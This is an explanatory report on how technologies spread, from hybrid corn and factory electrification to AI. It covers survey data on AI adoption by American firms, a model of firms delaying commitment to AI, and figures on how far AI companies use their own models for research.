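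In a district where *b* is 0.5, adoption takes 8.8 years to rise from 10% to 90%. If hybrids gave twice as many extra bushels there, doubling the profit per acre, *b* would be 2^0.70, or 1.62, times as high. At that value, 0.81, adoption would take 5.4 years, a little over a third less time. If the farms also had twice as many acres of corn, quadrupling the profit per farm, *b* would be 1.1 and adoption would take four years.

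More profitable technologies spread faster partly because people respond faster to a larger reward. A large gain is also easier to notice, as Griliches (1960) explains in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*. A farmer gets one harvest a year, and good or bad weather can hide a small improvement for several years. Griliches reproduces data from Iowa showing that farmers planted only a small fraction of their corn land with hybrids the first time they tried them. Only farmers who started very late, when they could see everyone else's results, planted a larger fraction at first.

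The two measures of profit account for about 60% of the variation in adoption speed between districts. Some of this could be an effect of poverty. Griliches found that a state's standard of living explained nothing more once he had allowed for profit, but he admitted that poor corn land and poor farmers went together so closely that their effects were hard to separate. He also warned against applying his numbers to other technologies, especially ones that need a large investment and improve less on what they replace.

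### Twelve innovations in industry

The economist Mansfield (1961), in *Technical Change and the Rate of Imitation*, studied how quickly firms imitate each other, using data on twelve important innovations in the coal, steel, brewing and railroad industries. These innovations, such as a new rolling mill for a steelmaker, were generally harder to try on a small scale than hybrid seed, which a farmer can plant in one corner of a field.

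He took the firms that had not yet adopted an innovation and assumed that the fraction of them who would do so in the next period depended on how many others already had, on how profitable the innovation was and on how much it cost to install. A simplified version of this assumption again leads to a logistic curve. He then explained the rate constant of each innovation by an equation of the form

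*b* = *c* + *αr* − *βs*

where *r* is the innovation's profitability compared with the firms' other investments, *s* is the initial investment as a share of a typical firm's assets, and *c* differs between industries. Both *α* and *β* are positive, so an innovation spreads faster if it is more profitable and more slowly if it ties up more of the firm's capital. Metcalfe, in *Ed Mansfield and the Diffusion of Innovation*, reports that profitability and capital cost typically account for nine tenths of the variation in *b*. This is less impressive than it sounds, because an equation with a separate constant for each of four industries has six numbers to adjust and only twelve innovations to fit.

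On average, it took five to ten years for half the firms in an industry to begin using an innovation, and in many cases it took longer. Half of the large coal producers had a continuous mining machine within about three years, but it took about fifteen years for half of the major pig iron producers to install by-product coke ovens, which recover gas and tar that older ovens wasted.

In *The Speed of Response of Firms to New Techniques* (1963), Mansfield found that large firms usually adopt new techniques sooner than small ones. Firms' growth, profits, cash reserves and the age of their presidents made no clear difference. Large firms adopt sooner partly because they have more opportunities to do so. A company with twenty plants is much more likely than a company with one to need to replace some equipment in a given year, and it counts as an adopter once it installs a single new machine in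 one plant.

A firm can take many years to go from first using a technology to using it fully. Mansfield studied 30 American railroads as they replaced steam locomotives with diesels. According to Metcalfe, he found that over 70% of them took more than eight years to finish, and a tenth took more than fourteen. Counting the railroads that owned at least one diesel would have made the change look complete years before it was. If half the firms in an industry have adopted a technology and each of them uses it for a fifth of its work, the technology does only a tenth of the industry's work.

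AI has spread both to new firms and within firms that already used it. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI staff and academics whom the company paid, found that about half of the recent growth in use of OpenAI's main business product came from firms that already had it.

### Rebuilding the factory

Firms often have to change a great deal around a technology before they get most of its benefit. Economists call spending on these changes *complementary investment*, which includes data, training, software and reorganization. The best-known example is factory electrification, which David describes in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Thomas Edison opened his first power stations in 1882, but electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, and did not supply half until around 1920.

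In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long shafts under the ceiling, and belts carried the power down to the machines. Builders gave factories several floors so that every machine would be close to a shaft. Machines stood where the shafts could reach them, so their layout did not always follow the order of the work. All the shafts turned even if only one machine was in use.

The first factory owners to buy an electric motor mostly put it where the steam engine had been and kept the shafts that drove the machines. This saved some fuel, but the large gains came later, when engineers gave each machine its own motor. Owners could then build light single-storey factories, arrange the machines in the order of the work, and stop one for repair without stopping the rest.

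But all this required a new building and people who knew how to design it. Owners whose old factories were sound had good reason to keep using them, so growing industries, which were building new plants anyway, moved first. Productivity growth in American manufacturing jumped in the 1920s, some forty years after Edison's stations opened, and David found that the growth of motor capacity statistically accounts for about half of the jump. Another cause of the delay was that electricity was expensive until utilities built large regional stations.

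An insurance company that gives its claims staff a chatbot is something like a factory that replaced its steam engine with an electric motor but kept its old layout. The chatbot may save each employee half an hour a day. To have AI settle simple claims from start to finish, the company would need to organize twenty years of inconsistent records, decide which claims a person must still see, retrain the staff for the harder cases, and find a way to catch errors that nobody is looking for any more.

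### Shorter lags, uneven depth

Newer technologies have spread faster than electrification did. Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), used data from 1820 to 2003 on up to 166 countries to estimate the lag between the invention of each of 15 technologies and its arrival in each country. The average lag was 45 years. A technology invented ten years after another had, on average, a lag about four years shorter. The lag can't keep falling at this rate indefinitely, since it would eventually be negative.

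These lags run until a country starts to use a technology, and they don't measure how much it uses it. Comin and Martí Mestieri later found that poor countries have been catching up with rich ones in how soon a technology arrives but falling further behind in how intensively they use it. Chatbots are an extreme case of faster arrival. A person almost anywhere with a phone could try ChatGPT within months of its launch, so for this kind of AI the arrival lag has nearly disappeared, and most of the remaining delay is in how intensively people use it.

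### "AI as Normal Technology"

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor apply this history to AI. They count even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the word doesn't mean unimportant. They claim that AI's effects will arrive over decades because people and institutions can absorb it only so fast, however capable the models are.

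*AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes between inventing a method, developing products from it, and the diffusion of those products. In a talk of the same name, Narayanan gives the language model as an example of an invention and the AI code editor as a product made from it. People first use the product for small things, such as writing simple apps for themselves, and later adapt what they do to suit it. A model's score on a test measures only the invention, and there is a big gap between a model that usually gets something right and a product that people can rely on.

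Narayanan and Kapoor expect the longest delays where mistakes do serious harm. They cite a program that the health-records company Epic sold to hospitals to warn of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals used it before outside researchers checked it at one of them and found that it missed two thirds of the patients who developed sepsis. A hospital that has learned from this will test the next program for longer, and regulators may also make it wait.

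The two men have since mostly clarified their view rather than revised it. Interest in the essay rose in August 2025, after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published the next month, they warned that these new supporters might have misunderstood it. The argument does not depend on models improving slowly, so neither a disappointing model like GPT-5 nor the much better models of 2026 are in themselves evidence for or against it.

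*AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI automates AI research within a few years. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in November 2025, was written jointly by Kokotajlo and others from both sides of the debate. They agreed that AI would be a normal technology until something like strong AI existed, and that strong AI would not be a normal technology if somebody built and deployed it in the next few years.

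### Does the history apply to software?

*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true. That may be right, but it doesn't affect whether the essay is correct. The reply's author acknowledges that it overlaps heavily with an earlier one by the writer Scott Alexander, who pointed out that individuals can adopt AI without waiting for their institutions.

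A more serious objection to the historical comparison is that AI requires little new equipment from its users. Coke ovens, locomotives and factories last for decades, and their owners had good reason to wear them out before buying new ones. Data centres are expensive, but a few companies build them for everyone else. A small firm can subscribe for $20 a month per person, use the computers it already has and cancel if it doesn't like the result. The investment term *s* in Mansfield's equation is then close to zero.

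This removes one large cause of delay, but free software can spread slowly too. In early 2025 OpenAI gave free users of ChatGPT a button for a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering. That August its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that fewer than 1% of them had been using reasoning on a given day. GPT-5 then began to switch reasoning on automatically when a question seemed to need it, and within days the share was 7%. So habits can slow the spread of a free technology, and a supplier can sometimes get around them quickly by changing the default, but only for uses that don't require the customer to change anything else.

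Trials are also much faster than they were for farmers. A lawyer can find out in an afternoon whether an AI system drafts a decent letter, but rare errors take much longer to detect. If a system makes a dangerous mistake in one prescription in 1,000, a clinic has to check about 3,000 prescriptions to have a 95% chance of seeing one. At 20 prescriptions a week, that takes nearly three years. A hundred clinics that pooled their records would need less than two weeks, though agreeing to pool them might take longer.

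Christiano responded to worries about slow deployment by arguing that better AI will do more of the work of deploying itself. This seems right about the technical work, but that is only part of deployment. Suppose a bank needs 24 months to rebuild its lending around AI, with ten months for connecting systems and cleaning data and fourteen for audits, approvals and negotiations with staff. If AI does the technical work ten times as fast, the bank saves nine months but still needs fifteen. To save much more, the bank would have to let AI speed up the decisions too, either by preparing them so well that people can decide quickly or by making the decisions itself.

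Competition could also spread AI when established firms aren't persuaded to adopt it. A new lender with few staff and no old systems can organise itself around AI from the start, as the growing industries did with electric motors, and take customers from the bank. How fast that happens depends on how easily customers can switch and how hard it is to get a banking licence. It would probably be fastest in software, slower in lending and slowest in hospitals.

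Rapid improvement in AI can give firms a reason to delay adopting it. The insurer in the earlier example might spend two years building checks for one model's typical errors, then find that the next model makes different errors or hardly needs the checks. The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg argued in the 1970s that a firm expecting much better industrial machinery soon may sensibly put off buying the current version. Waiting makes much more sense for an expensive reorganization than for a cheap subscription, so fast progress could encourage many firms to use AI while discouraging them from reorganizing around it.

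Companies need much of this reorganization to work around the gaps in what weaker AI can do. They would need far less of it for an AI system that could join like a new remote employee, read the files, ask colleagues questions and take over a whole job, because they already know how to take on staff. Such a system would be close to strong AI. The obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor describe are therefore highest for weaker AI and may fall as AI gets closer to strong AI, except where the law or a customer requires a human.

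Fitting one logistic curve to the use of AI is not a sound way to predict when AI will be widely used. While adoption is still low, a logistic curve is almost the same as an exponential one, and the data provide very little information about where adoption will level off. Metcalfe adds that an innovation rarely stays fixed as it spreads. The product improves and its price changes, often because it is spreading, so the curve's rate constant and ceiling change too. The older technology may also improve in response.

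If weaker AI spread as fast as hybrid corn did in Iowa, where the corn was highly profitable and needed almost no new equipment, it would take more than four years to go from doing a tenth of the work it is suited to in the economy to doing nine tenths. At the speed hybrid corn spread in Kansas, it would take nearly ten years. Davidson's median for the whole takeoff was about three years.

Narayanan and Kapoor have good evidence that hospitals and banks will take years to use AI deeply, but it has no bearing on how soon the companies training the next model will reach strong AI.

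## How fast firms, above all large ones, have taken up AI

The main official record of AI use by American firms is the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which the Census Bureau runs every two weeks. According to Willison (2026), *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, the bureau divides a sample of 1.2 million businesses into six panels of about 200,000 and surveys one panel at a time. Each firm gets the questions once every twelve weeks, and consecutive surveys go to different firms. The sample excludes farms and businesses without employees.

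According to the Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology*, staff adjust the results by state and number of employees to allow for firms that don't reply. To publish the results quickly, they do not edit the answers, so the figures are what firms report about themselves.

Until November 2025, the bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". It then changed that phrase to "in any of its business functions". A furniture maker that used AI only to write job advertisements could truthfully answer no to the old question and yes to the new one.

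*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) reports that 10% of firms said yes to the old question in October 2025. A few weeks later, 17.3% said yes to the new one, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which reproduces the bureau's national figures. Nearly all of that jump must come from the change in wording. By the survey covering September 21 to October 4, 2026, the share had reached 24.6%, up about seven points in under eleven months. Five of those seven points came after early May.

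Use is highest in large firms. Willison averaged the six surveys up to early October, which takes in every panel once:

| Employees | Share using AI |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | 23.3% |
| 5–9 | 21.1% |
| 10–19 | 22.1% |
| 20–49 | 23.8% |
| 50–99 | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 40.7% |

In February, around 30% of the largest firms used AI. Use among the smallest firms began to rise later. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that AI use did not change significantly between December and May among firms with fewer than 20 employees, and that fewer than 20% of firms with one to four employees used AI in May.

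AI use varies about as much by industry as by firm size. In the spring, 39.7% of firms in the information sector and 33.9% in finance and insurance used AI, compared with about 14% in retail. Use in health care and social assistance reached 27.6% in early October, slightly above the national rate, but nursing homes and other residential care used AI at about half the rate of doctors' offices and other outpatient care.

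Large firms lead in other countries too. Britain's statistics office, the ONS, found in June 2026 that 49% of businesses with 250 or more employees used at least one AI technology, against 28% of those with fewer than ten. Across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, 52% of large firms used AI in 2025, compared with 20% of all firms with at least ten employees, according to WAM's *AI adoption accelerates across OECD; major gaps persist among businesses and generations* (2026).

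### The fall of 2025

For a few months in 2025, Census figures seemed to show AI use falling at large American firms. In September the investment firm Apollo Global Management published a chart in which the share of firms with 250 or more employees that used AI fell from about 14% in July to 12% in August. In November Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* reported a sharp fall at the largest businesses and called demand for AI "surprisingly flimsy".

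Both relied on the old question. When the bureau began asking about AI use in any business function, about 30% of firms in the same size group said yes within three months. Some of those firms had probably started using AI in between, but the old question must have missed more than half of the large firms that used it. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* explains that the old question left out hiring, accounting, project management and AI tools built into other software. A large company is likely to start with these uses, because a mistake in an internal memo does less harm than a mistake in a product.

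Some large firms may have stopped using AI in production that summer, but a two-point dip can also arise by chance, since each survey goes to different firms. The new national series fell from 18.9% to 17.5% between two surveys in early 2026 and returned to 18.9% a month later.

Among firms of all sizes, the share using AI kept rising through 2025. Allen (2026) calculated in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* that it grew by 68% in the year to September, as measured by the old question. At the start of 2025, about 9% of firms expected to be using AI within six months, and the Federal Reserve (2026) found that about that share were using it by the end of June.

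A Census economist told Ramp that the rewording meant starting again and losing the ability to track growth since 2023. The comparable record of AI use in American firms is therefore only about a year long.

### The "Super Intelligence" question

The bureau changed the question again in October 2026. President Trump had signed Executive Order 14434 on September 29, directing federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence". Since the collection that began on October 19, the bureau has asked firms whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this was formerly called AI. It kept the same sample and two-week period, but replaced its list of examples, which had named techniques such as machine learning and voice recognition, with one that describes jobs such as marketing, pricing and customer service.

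The share answering yes fell from 24.6% to 24.2%, then rose to 25.0% in the next survey. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* reports larger changes in the other answers, with "do not know" rising from 9.6% to 13.9% and "no" falling from 65.8% to 61.9%. Among firms that gave a definite answer, the share saying yes rose from 27% to 28%. The timing is consistent with the new name having confused people, but nobody has shown that it did. A fall of less than half a point across a change of wording is not evidence that firms are using AI less.

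### Why other surveys find two or three times as much

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, conducted between November 2025 and January 2026. On average across the four countries, 69% of firms used AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that 18% of American firms used AI, based on a longer set of AI questions that the Census Bureau added to its survey in almost the same months.

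Part of the gap arises because the Census Bureau counts every firm equally, and small firms far outnumber large ones. A bakery with three employees counts as much as a bank with 50,000. When Bonney and colleagues weighted firms by employment, the share using AI rose from 18% to 32%. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, it was 50 to 60%.

The surveys also ask different questions. The Census Bureau asks about AI use in the last two weeks, while Yotzov and colleagues asked whether the firm currently uses AI. Their respondents were mostly chief executives and finance chiefs, more than two thirds of whom use AI themselves in a typical week. Someone who filled in the Census form at a large company might not know whether other departments were using AI.

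Workers can also use AI without their employer adopting it. Allen cites a survey in which about 41% of individuals reported using generative AI for work in November 2025. Bonney and colleagues found workers using AI at some firms that had not adopted it, and no reported use by workers at some firms that had.

*AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares several other measures, which count different things. Ramp, which tracks payments by more than 85,000 American businesses, found that 55.9% of the firms in its sample paid for an AI product in September 2026. The consultancy McKinsey found that nearly nine in ten respondents worked at organizations that regularly used AI in at least one function, though 36% of respondents worked at companies with revenue above $1 billion.

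The Census figures are the best guide to how many American firms use AI and how quickly that number is growing, because the sample is very large and represents the whole country. The employment-weighted share is a better guide to what fraction of workers are at firms that use AI.

A later version of the executive survey shows 78% of firms using AI, up from 69%. This version, from October, covers nearly 9,000 executives in seven countries, according to 24 Chasa's *Парадоксът на 2026* (2026). The rise may partly reflect the three countries added since the earlier version.

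### How deep the use goes

Most firms that have adopted AI use it for only a few things. The Census supplement asked about 15 business functions, from finance to research, and 57% of adopters used AI in three or fewer. The most common were sales and marketing, strategy, and IT. In firms whose workers used AI, the main uses were writing, analysing documents and looking things up, and 65% of these firms used it for three or fewer kinds of task. Only 2% of firms reported cutting jobs because of AI.

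The executives Yotzov and colleagues surveyed used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, less than 4% of a 40-hour week. Small firms that are keen on AI show a similar gap between using it and relying on it. According to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026), 86% of 2,473 businesses that had been through a Goldman Sachs training programme used AI in August 2026, but only 18% of those using it had fully integrated it into their core operations. Owners who sign up for business training are not typical, so the 86% doesn't apply to small firms in general.

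Yu and colleagues tried to measure directly how deeply companies in the S&P 500, an index of the largest American public companies, use AI. They picked out the paragraphs that mentioned AI in each company's annual reports to the US financial regulator from 2016 to 2025. A language model, GPT-5-mini, then scored the company from 1 to 5, and the researchers checked its scores by hand. A company that mentions AI only as a risk or as something its competitors do gets a 1. A 4 requires AI in regular production with stated financial aims, and a 5 requires AI at the core of the company's strategy and throughout its operations.

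In 2025, 11% of the companies scored 5 and another 10% scored 4. The total of 21% is close to the Census figure but measures something very different, because these companies are all large and a 4 requires more than a few office chatbots. Two thirds of the companies scoring 5 were technology companies. About 62% of technology companies scored 4 or 5, compared with at most about one in seven of the rest.

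Annual reports have an advantage over surveys, because the law forbids materially false statements in them. But a company that uses AI heavily may leave it out of its report if it doesn't think investors need to know. A company can also score highly because it sells AI rather than uses it. The chip designer Nvidia gets a 5, but AI would be at the core of its strategy even if its own staff never used it. So the true share of large companies that rely on AI in their own work could be somewhat higher or lower than 21%.

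AI use within firms is growing much faster than the number of firms using it. Chatterji and colleagues measured how much text OpenAI's business version of ChatGPT produced for its customers. Between June 2025 and March 2026, the total grew sevenfold. Among firms that had already adopted the product by June 2025, it grew nearly fourfold, doubling about every four and a half months. By comparison, the Census share of firms using AI rose from 17.3% in mid-November to 19.1% in late March.

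This is strong evidence that light users can become heavier users quickly, but it covers only one company's product. It does not show that AI did four times as much of these firms' work, because newer models may write longer answers to the same question, and the extra text is not always useful.

Some large companies are moving from chatbots to agents, which carry out a series of steps by themselves. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) found that 40% of respondents at companies with revenue above $1 billion said their company was scaling up agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share at smaller companies stayed at 22%. Almost a third of all respondents said their organization had decided not to buy a piece of software because it could build its own with AI coding tools.

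### What firms have gained so far

In the executive survey, 89% of firms said AI had no effect on their sales per employee over the previous three years, and more than 90% said it had no effect on employment. The firms expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. According to 24 Chasa, the October revision found that AI had added only 0.2% to annual productivity growth.

Companies that use AI heavily may do worse before they do better. Yu and colleagues found that profit margins followed a "J-curve". Margins dipped as companies moved from no AI to some, and were higher among companies with AI in production or deep in their operations. This is probably because companies pay for new systems and retraining before they benefit. The researchers found no clear link between AI and revenue per employee, and they do not claim that AI caused the higher profits. Profitable companies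 can also better afford to try AI.

Software shows how a large gain in one task can produce a small gain overall. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but the number of software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. People still have to decide what to build, test it and persuade others to use it. If writing code takes half of a project's time, even an AI that does it in almost no time can only cut the total by about half.

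### Fitting a curve to the Census figures

On a logistic curve, the natural logarithm of the odds of adoption rises by the same amount, *b*, every year. Two points on the curve are enough to estimate *b*, assuming every firm will eventually adopt.

| Survey period ending | Share *P* | Odds *P*/(1 − *P*) | Logarithm of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 16, 2025 | 17.3% | 0.209 | −1.564 |
| October 4, 2026 | 24.6% | 0.326 | −1.120 |

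The logarithm of the odds rose by 0.444 in 322 days, or 0.88 years, so *b* is about 0.5 a year. When half of all firms use AI, the odds are 1 and their logarithm is zero. At 0.5 a year, the logarithm would rise from −1.120 to zero in about 2.2 years, by the end of 2028. Use would reach 90% in 2033. Hybrid corn spread in Georgia at about this speed.

In METR's fit for models released since 2023, the length of task that AI can do doubles about every four months. If that pace continues, it would double six or seven times in those 2.2 years, and the typical firm would take its first step with models that can do tasks about a hundred times as long as today's models can.

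The estimate depends heavily on the assumed ceiling, which nobody knows. Here is what happens to the same two points with lower ceilings:

| Ceiling | Rate *b* | Years until half of all firms use AI |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 | 2.2 |
| 80% | 0.54 | 2.5 |
| 60% | 0.61 | 3.2 |
| 50% | 0.69 | never |

A two-point fit also ignores the data in between, and growth has not been steady. The rate was 0.3 or 0.4 a year before May and 0.6 or 0.7 after, depending on whether one splits the series at the beginning or the middle of the month. At 0.7, half of firms would use AI by the spring of 2028. Less than a year of data can't show whether the faster rate will last.

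Firms' own expectations are a rough check on the figure of 2.2 years. The trade publication TechInformed reports that the US Bureau of Economic Analysis compared what firms predicted with what they did. In 2023 firms expected the share using AI to grow by over a quarter in six months, and it grew by 14%. By late 2025 their predictions were more accurate. Over 20% expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were. In late April 2026, 23.0% expected to use it over the following six months, and by early October 24.6% did. Firms now seem to be adopting AI slightly faster than they expect, which gives some reason to think that 2.2 years is too long.

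Large firms will reach half much sooner. The rise from about 30% to 40.7% between February and October implies that half of firms with 250 or more employees will use AI in the first half of 2027. The scores from annual reports give a later date for deep use. The share of S&P 500 companies scoring 4 or 5 rose from 5% in 2022 to 21% in 2025. A logistic curve through those two points also has a rate of about 0.5 and reaches half in 2028. That date is probably too early, because the technology companies that produced much of the growth have less room left to grow, and the others have moved more slowly.

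### Why large firms move first

A large firm can spread the cost of an AI system over more work. Suppose it costs $500,000 to connect a model to a company's customer records and test it, and each employee who uses it saves the company $1,000 a year. With 5,000 such employees, the system pays for itself in about five weeks, while with 50 it takes ten years. According to the OECD report that WAM describes, the main obstacles for smaller firms include a lack of finance, digital infrastructure and specialist skills.

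Large firms also tend to have more of what AI needs around it. Chatterji and colleagues compared American public companies that had bought ChatGPT's business version with those that had not. The buyers were larger and more valuable, and spent more on research and on sales and administration. Such companies are more likely to have organized data and people who know how to use it. (Some of the companies without ChatGPT may have bought a rival's product, which would make the real difference hard to judge.)

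Many firms don't need to build or choose an AI system, because a supplier adds AI to software they already use. A company with 20,000 people on one email program can give all of them an AI assistant by switching on a feature. The company then counts as an adopter even if most of them ignore the assistant. As in the industries Mansfield studied, a large firm counts as an adopter if any part of it uses the technology, so part of large firms' lead in adoption doesn't reflect how much AI they use.

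### What holds them back

Size can also delay adoption. A small firm's owner can start using a chatbot right away, while a large bank may first need lawyers to approve the contract, security staff to approve the connection to customer data, and managers to approve the changes to people's jobs. Nobody has measured how much time these approvals add across firms, but the OECD report lists uncertainty about the law and data protection, and difficulty connecting AI to existing systems, among the obstacles firms face.

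Old systems cause trouble because a model can use only the information that reaches it. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, studied businesses whose own software sends work to Anthropic's models. In 77% of uses the business handed over a whole task, compared with about half among people using Anthropic's chatbot. The cost of a task seemed to have little effect on what businesses used AI for. In complex work, they seemed to be limited by the difficulty of getting the right information to the model, which may require a firm to modernize its records first. For example, a company whose repair history is split between six databases and a retired engineer's notebook would need to bring those records together before handing its maintenance planning to AI.

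A large firm also has to think about the firms it supplies and buys from. If a carmaker's AI orders the wrong parts, its suppliers make the wrong parts. Yu and colleagues argue that such connections make business leaders cautious. They cite a model by the economists Acemoglu and Lensman in which it is best to adopt a new technology gradually if it may do serious harm, because people then learn of the harm while they can still avoid most of it. The model also implies that faster-growing technologies should be adopted more slowly.

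### Waiting for a better model

A firm may also wait because it expects better AI soon. Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, who works at a venture capital firm, models a company that can install AI now, run a small pilot first, or wait a year and then decide. Each choice has a value:

install now = *Akm* − *I* + *δA*(*k* + *d*)[*m* + *ρ*(*μ* − *m*)]

pilot = −*p* + *δ* × the average of max(*A*(*k* + *ℓ*)*M* − *I*, 0)

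wait = *δ* × the average of max(*AkM* − *I*, 0)

Here *m* is how good AI is today, *M* is how good it will be next year, and *μ* is the average of *M*'s possible values. *k* is the company's skill at using AI, *A* is how much the work is worth, and *δ* discounts next year's money. The company spends *I* to install AI and learns *d* from doing so, or spends *p* on a pilot and learns *ℓ*. The most important quantity is *ρ*, the share of next year's improvement that a system installed today could use without a second installation.

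In this example, a bank would pay $15 million to install an AI system and earn $10 million from it this year. That system could capture only a quarter of any later improvement. A pilot would cost $2 million and make the bank a fifth better at using AI. For simplicity, the example ignores discounting and assumes the bank learns nothing extra by installing straight away. The table shows what each choice is worth over two years, depending on how much a new system would earn next year before any benefit from the pilot.

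| Choice | Next year's AI earns $20 million | Next year's AI earns $30 million |
|---|---|---|
| Install now | $7.5 million | $10 million |
| Pilot, then install | $7 million | $19 million |
| Wait, then install | $5 million | $15 million |

The bank should install now if AI progress is slower. If progress is faster, it should run a pilot, and even doing nothing for a year is better than installing now. Better AI makes every choice more valuable, but it helps most if the bank has not yet committed to the old version.

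Uncertainty has a similar effect. If next year's AI is equally likely to earn $10 million or $50 million, the average is still $30 million and installing now is still worth $10 million. But waiting becomes worth $17.5 million and a pilot $20.5 million, because the bank can cancel the installation if the AI turns out badly.

The bank can avoid much of this problem by building a system that lets it replace the model easily. If the system captured three quarters of the improvement, installing now would be worth $20 million in the fast case, slightly more than the pilot. Replacing the model is easy with a chatbot subscription, because the supplier does it, but much harder for a firm that has reorganized around one model.

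Tewari's argument is theoretical, and he tests it only with invented numbers. He also leaves out competitors. A bank that waits while its rivals install AI could permanently lose customers, and fear of this could push many firms to install it sooner than is optimal in his model. Still, the model plausibly explains why many firms use AI but few depend on it. Tewari also cites research by Gandhi and colleagues, who found that firms with more workers exposed to generative AI cut investment after a widely used assistant came out in late 2022.

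The model includes only one later year, so a firm that waits must then install AI or give up. Real firms face the choice again whenever better AI seems to be on its way. A bank could reasonably run pilots for as long as AI kept improving quickly, and it might still be running them when strong AI arrived.

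## Strong systems used inside AI companies before release

An AI company can use a new model as soon as it has trained it, so a bank that keeps running pilots is waiting for models that its supplier may already be using. The AI company has no contract to negotiate, already holds the code and records the model needs, and has engineers who know how earlier versions tended to fail. It uses the model first for AI research, because that is the work it does.

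Using strong systems inside AI companies before release can shorten the early period. An AI company that uses its own model immediately gets the next model sooner, whereas a bank that adopts AI a year late delays only its own gains. If strong AI first appears as a research prototype, as Yudkowsky expects, it could do a great deal of work before anyone outside the company had tried it. The models of 2026 do not seem to be strong AI, but their developers have published enough to show how much the companies rely on these models.

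### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its software in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. Writing code is only part of research, and more code means more to check. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the constraint at Anthropic.

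In September Anthropic published a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI working with no human in the loop). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. For example, a researcher might ask for a particular change to a training program. At AL4, where Anthropic says Claude "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. Here the researcher might ask why a training run keeps failing.

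By this measure, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. About 30,000 agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time.

Anthropic built the index from its own records, including Slack messages, and used its own models to rate the work, so outsiders can't check the result. A quarter of the work may also include much less than a quarter of the important decisions. Anthropic has tested Claude's judgment separately, by comparing the next step Claude would take in a research session with the one a human chose. gentic.news reports that the best model's choice was better than the human's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. That is a fairly large change in five months, and judgment is the skill researchers most often name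 as their own.

OpenAI said on September 6 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", its term for a system that does clearly specified research jobs under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't include a success rate. A person had to step in at least once on over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed, and in October the agents still failed at more than half of the tasks that take a human two to four hours.

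In mid-August, OpenAI's research staff ran agents for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, up from less than one before June. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that this figure measures how much work the company hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning. Experiments per researcher were higher in August than in any month since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, but researchers also had much more computing power.

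### Whether the research has become faster

A company could hand most of its research to AI and still progress at nearly the old pace if the remaining human work took as long as before. The best evidence on how much AI speeds up progress is METR's assessment of Anthropic, which put the company's progress at about twice its earlier rate. Infobae reports that on Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, its models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of it to AI but considers that share very uncertain. If the share is right, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast as before.

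The estimate could be too high, because progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. But few people outside the companies expected even a speed-up this large. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to thezvi. *My picture of the present in AI*, written before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, put the speed-up at OpenAI and Anthropic at 1.6 times for engineering alone.

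Anthropic's staff report far larger gains. In a March poll of 130 researchers, the median estimate was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that by October, those using the best internal model estimated around twelve times as much on average. METR gives these answers very little weight. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier staff survey for its small sample and its framing.

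A large speedup on some research tasks is consistent with a much smaller speedup overall. If AI made half of the research process twelve times as fast and left the other half unchanged, the whole process would be 1.85 times as fast. For a much larger overall speedup, AI would have to speed up the work that people still do, such as deciding which experiments should get the most computing power.

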